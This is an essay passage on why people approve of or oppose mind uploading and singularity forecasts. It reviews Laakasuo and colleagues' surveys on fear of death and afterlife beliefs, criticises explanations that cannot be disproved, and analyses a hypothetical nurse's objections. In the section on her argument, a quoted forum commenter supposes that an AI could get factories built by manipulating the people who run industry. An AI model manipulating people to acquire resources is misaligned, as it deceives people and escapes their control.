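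The studies were exploratory and tested many possible predictors without firm hypotheses. As Laakasuo and colleagues point out, testing twelve unrelated variables at the usual 5% threshold gives a 46% chance of at least one false positive (1 − 0.95¹²). Repeating the studies reduces this risk, and several links that appeared in only one or two of them are probably false. The participants were also volunteers, so they may have been more curious than most people.

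### Fear of death and belief in an afterlife

In Study 2, people who were more anxious about death approved of uploading slightly more, by 0.15 points for each point of anxiety. The link was no longer significant once the researchers included sexual disgust in the analysis. This result gives limited support to the critics' claim that transhumanists hope to escape death, and is weak evidence against Wood, who was writing mainly about fear for the whole species. The paper also links approval of uploading to condemnation of suicide, but it describes the suicide scale as running in the opposite direction, which makes that result hard to interpret.

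Wood's suggestion about souls has more support. Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues (2023), in *Would you exchange your soul for immortality*, gave a similar story to 1,007 English speakers online. Average approval was 4.58 out of 7 among people who believed that the mind ends with the body, 4.21 among those who were unsure, and 3.91 among those who believed in some kind of afterlife. This order fits Wood's suggestion. Yet even the believers were almost neutral on average, so belief in an afterlife does little to explain real hostility. The story may also have influenced participants' answers about the afterlife, which they gave after reading it.

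People who felt that their lives mattered in the grand scheme of things also approved less of mind uploading. The correlation was −0.19, which accounts for less than 4% of the variation. This could reflect a fear of demotion, as Wood would argue, but people who are content with their lives may also be less interested in a second life inside a computer.

Ernest Becker's ideas also inspired terror management theory, which says that people cope with the knowledge of death by clinging to beliefs that promise some form of survival. Laakasuo and colleagues describe two studies of life extension based on this theory. In one, religious people thought medical immortality less plausible than non-religious people did. In the other, the prospect of life extension reduced atheists' fear of death, but the prospect of a surviving soul did not. Both results suggest that people respond best to the kind of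 immortality that fits their existing beliefs. However, a recent review casts some doubt on the theory's account of religion, because it found little or no connection between religious belief and fear of death.

None of the uploading studies gave participants a date for the singularity or asked whether they believed in one. People can approve of uploading or be horrified by it regardless of how soon they expect it. A direct test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could give half their participants an article saying the singularity will arrive in 2045, and the other half the same article giving it a 50% chance of arriving by 2050. If Wood is right about the first of his seven habits, the second article should anger fewer people.

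### Explanations that fit every answer

Some psychological explanations leave critics no way to prove them wrong, because they explain alarm as a feeling of being threatened and indifference as a lack of imagination. In 2011 the novelist William Gibson, who coined the word "cyberspace", made fun of the "geek rapture" and called cyberspace quaint. Singularity Utopia replied in an essay that science fiction writers probably felt threatened because reality was outdoing their stories. The essay also predicted that Gibson would find even immortality and travel to other planets boring.

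Wood's account of denial has the same weakness, because it is confirmed if a critic admits to being afraid and can still hold if she says she isn't, since she may be hiding the fear from herself. To make the account testable, Wood would have to say in advance what a critic without this fear would do differently.

Critics of transhumanism make the same mistake when they explain forecasts by the forecaster's motives. They can say that a man who predicts the singularity within his lifetime hopes it will save him, and that one who predicts human extinction enjoys feeling important. By that reasoning, hardly any forecast would count as sincere.

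Even if a psychologist proved that everyone who argues about the singularity, on either side, is terrified of death, that wouldn't show which side is right about whether it will happen by 2045. Motives matter more when a person asks to be trusted than when she gives reasons that other people can check. For example, readers can check Titotal's arithmetic about shrinking doubling times, and it would be just as correct if he had written it in a panic.

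### One reaction taken apart

Imagine a nurse called Ruth who reads that the singularity will arrive in 2045 and leaves this comment:

> People have been promising this for decades. Computers come out of factories, and nobody can wish a factory into existence. My ward is short of nurses while billionaires spend fortunes on living forever. The whole thing makes my skin crawl.

Her first two sentences are about evidence. Some early dates did fail, though this counts against a new date mainly if it uses the same method. A reader of Astral Codex Ten made a similar point about factories, writing that "you can't run code on imaginary hardware". Another commenter replied that industry already makes huge numbers of computers, so an AI would only have to manipulate the people who run that industry. Ruth's point is a good argument against a singularity that takes a few weeks, but it is much weaker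 against 2045, because companies can build many factories in nineteen years.

Her complaint about the ward is moral. It would hold even if the predicted date were right, and a graph of falling computer prices would not answer it. Somebody could reply that AI might eventually relieve the shortage of nurses, or that taxing the billionaires would pay for more nurses now. Both replies address her complaint without settling when the singularity will come.

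Her last sentence expresses a feeling, which isn't evidence about what machines will be able to do in 2045, though it might be a reason to think harder about whether people should want them. Leon Kass, who chaired the US President's Council on Bioethics, condemned such technologies partly because they disgusted him, and wrote of the "wisdom of repugnance". *Eutopia is Scary* gives a reason to be careful with that idea. In it, Yudkowsky imagines bringing Benjamin Franklin to the early twenty-first century, where he would probably agree that life had improved but also find it disgusting and frightening.

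Ruth may be able to say what disgusts her. Perhaps she thinks that an uploaded patient would be dead and that her family would be talking to a copy. People can discuss that argument on its merits. A transhumanist who tells her she is in denial about death has not answered it and has also ignored what she said about factories and nurses.
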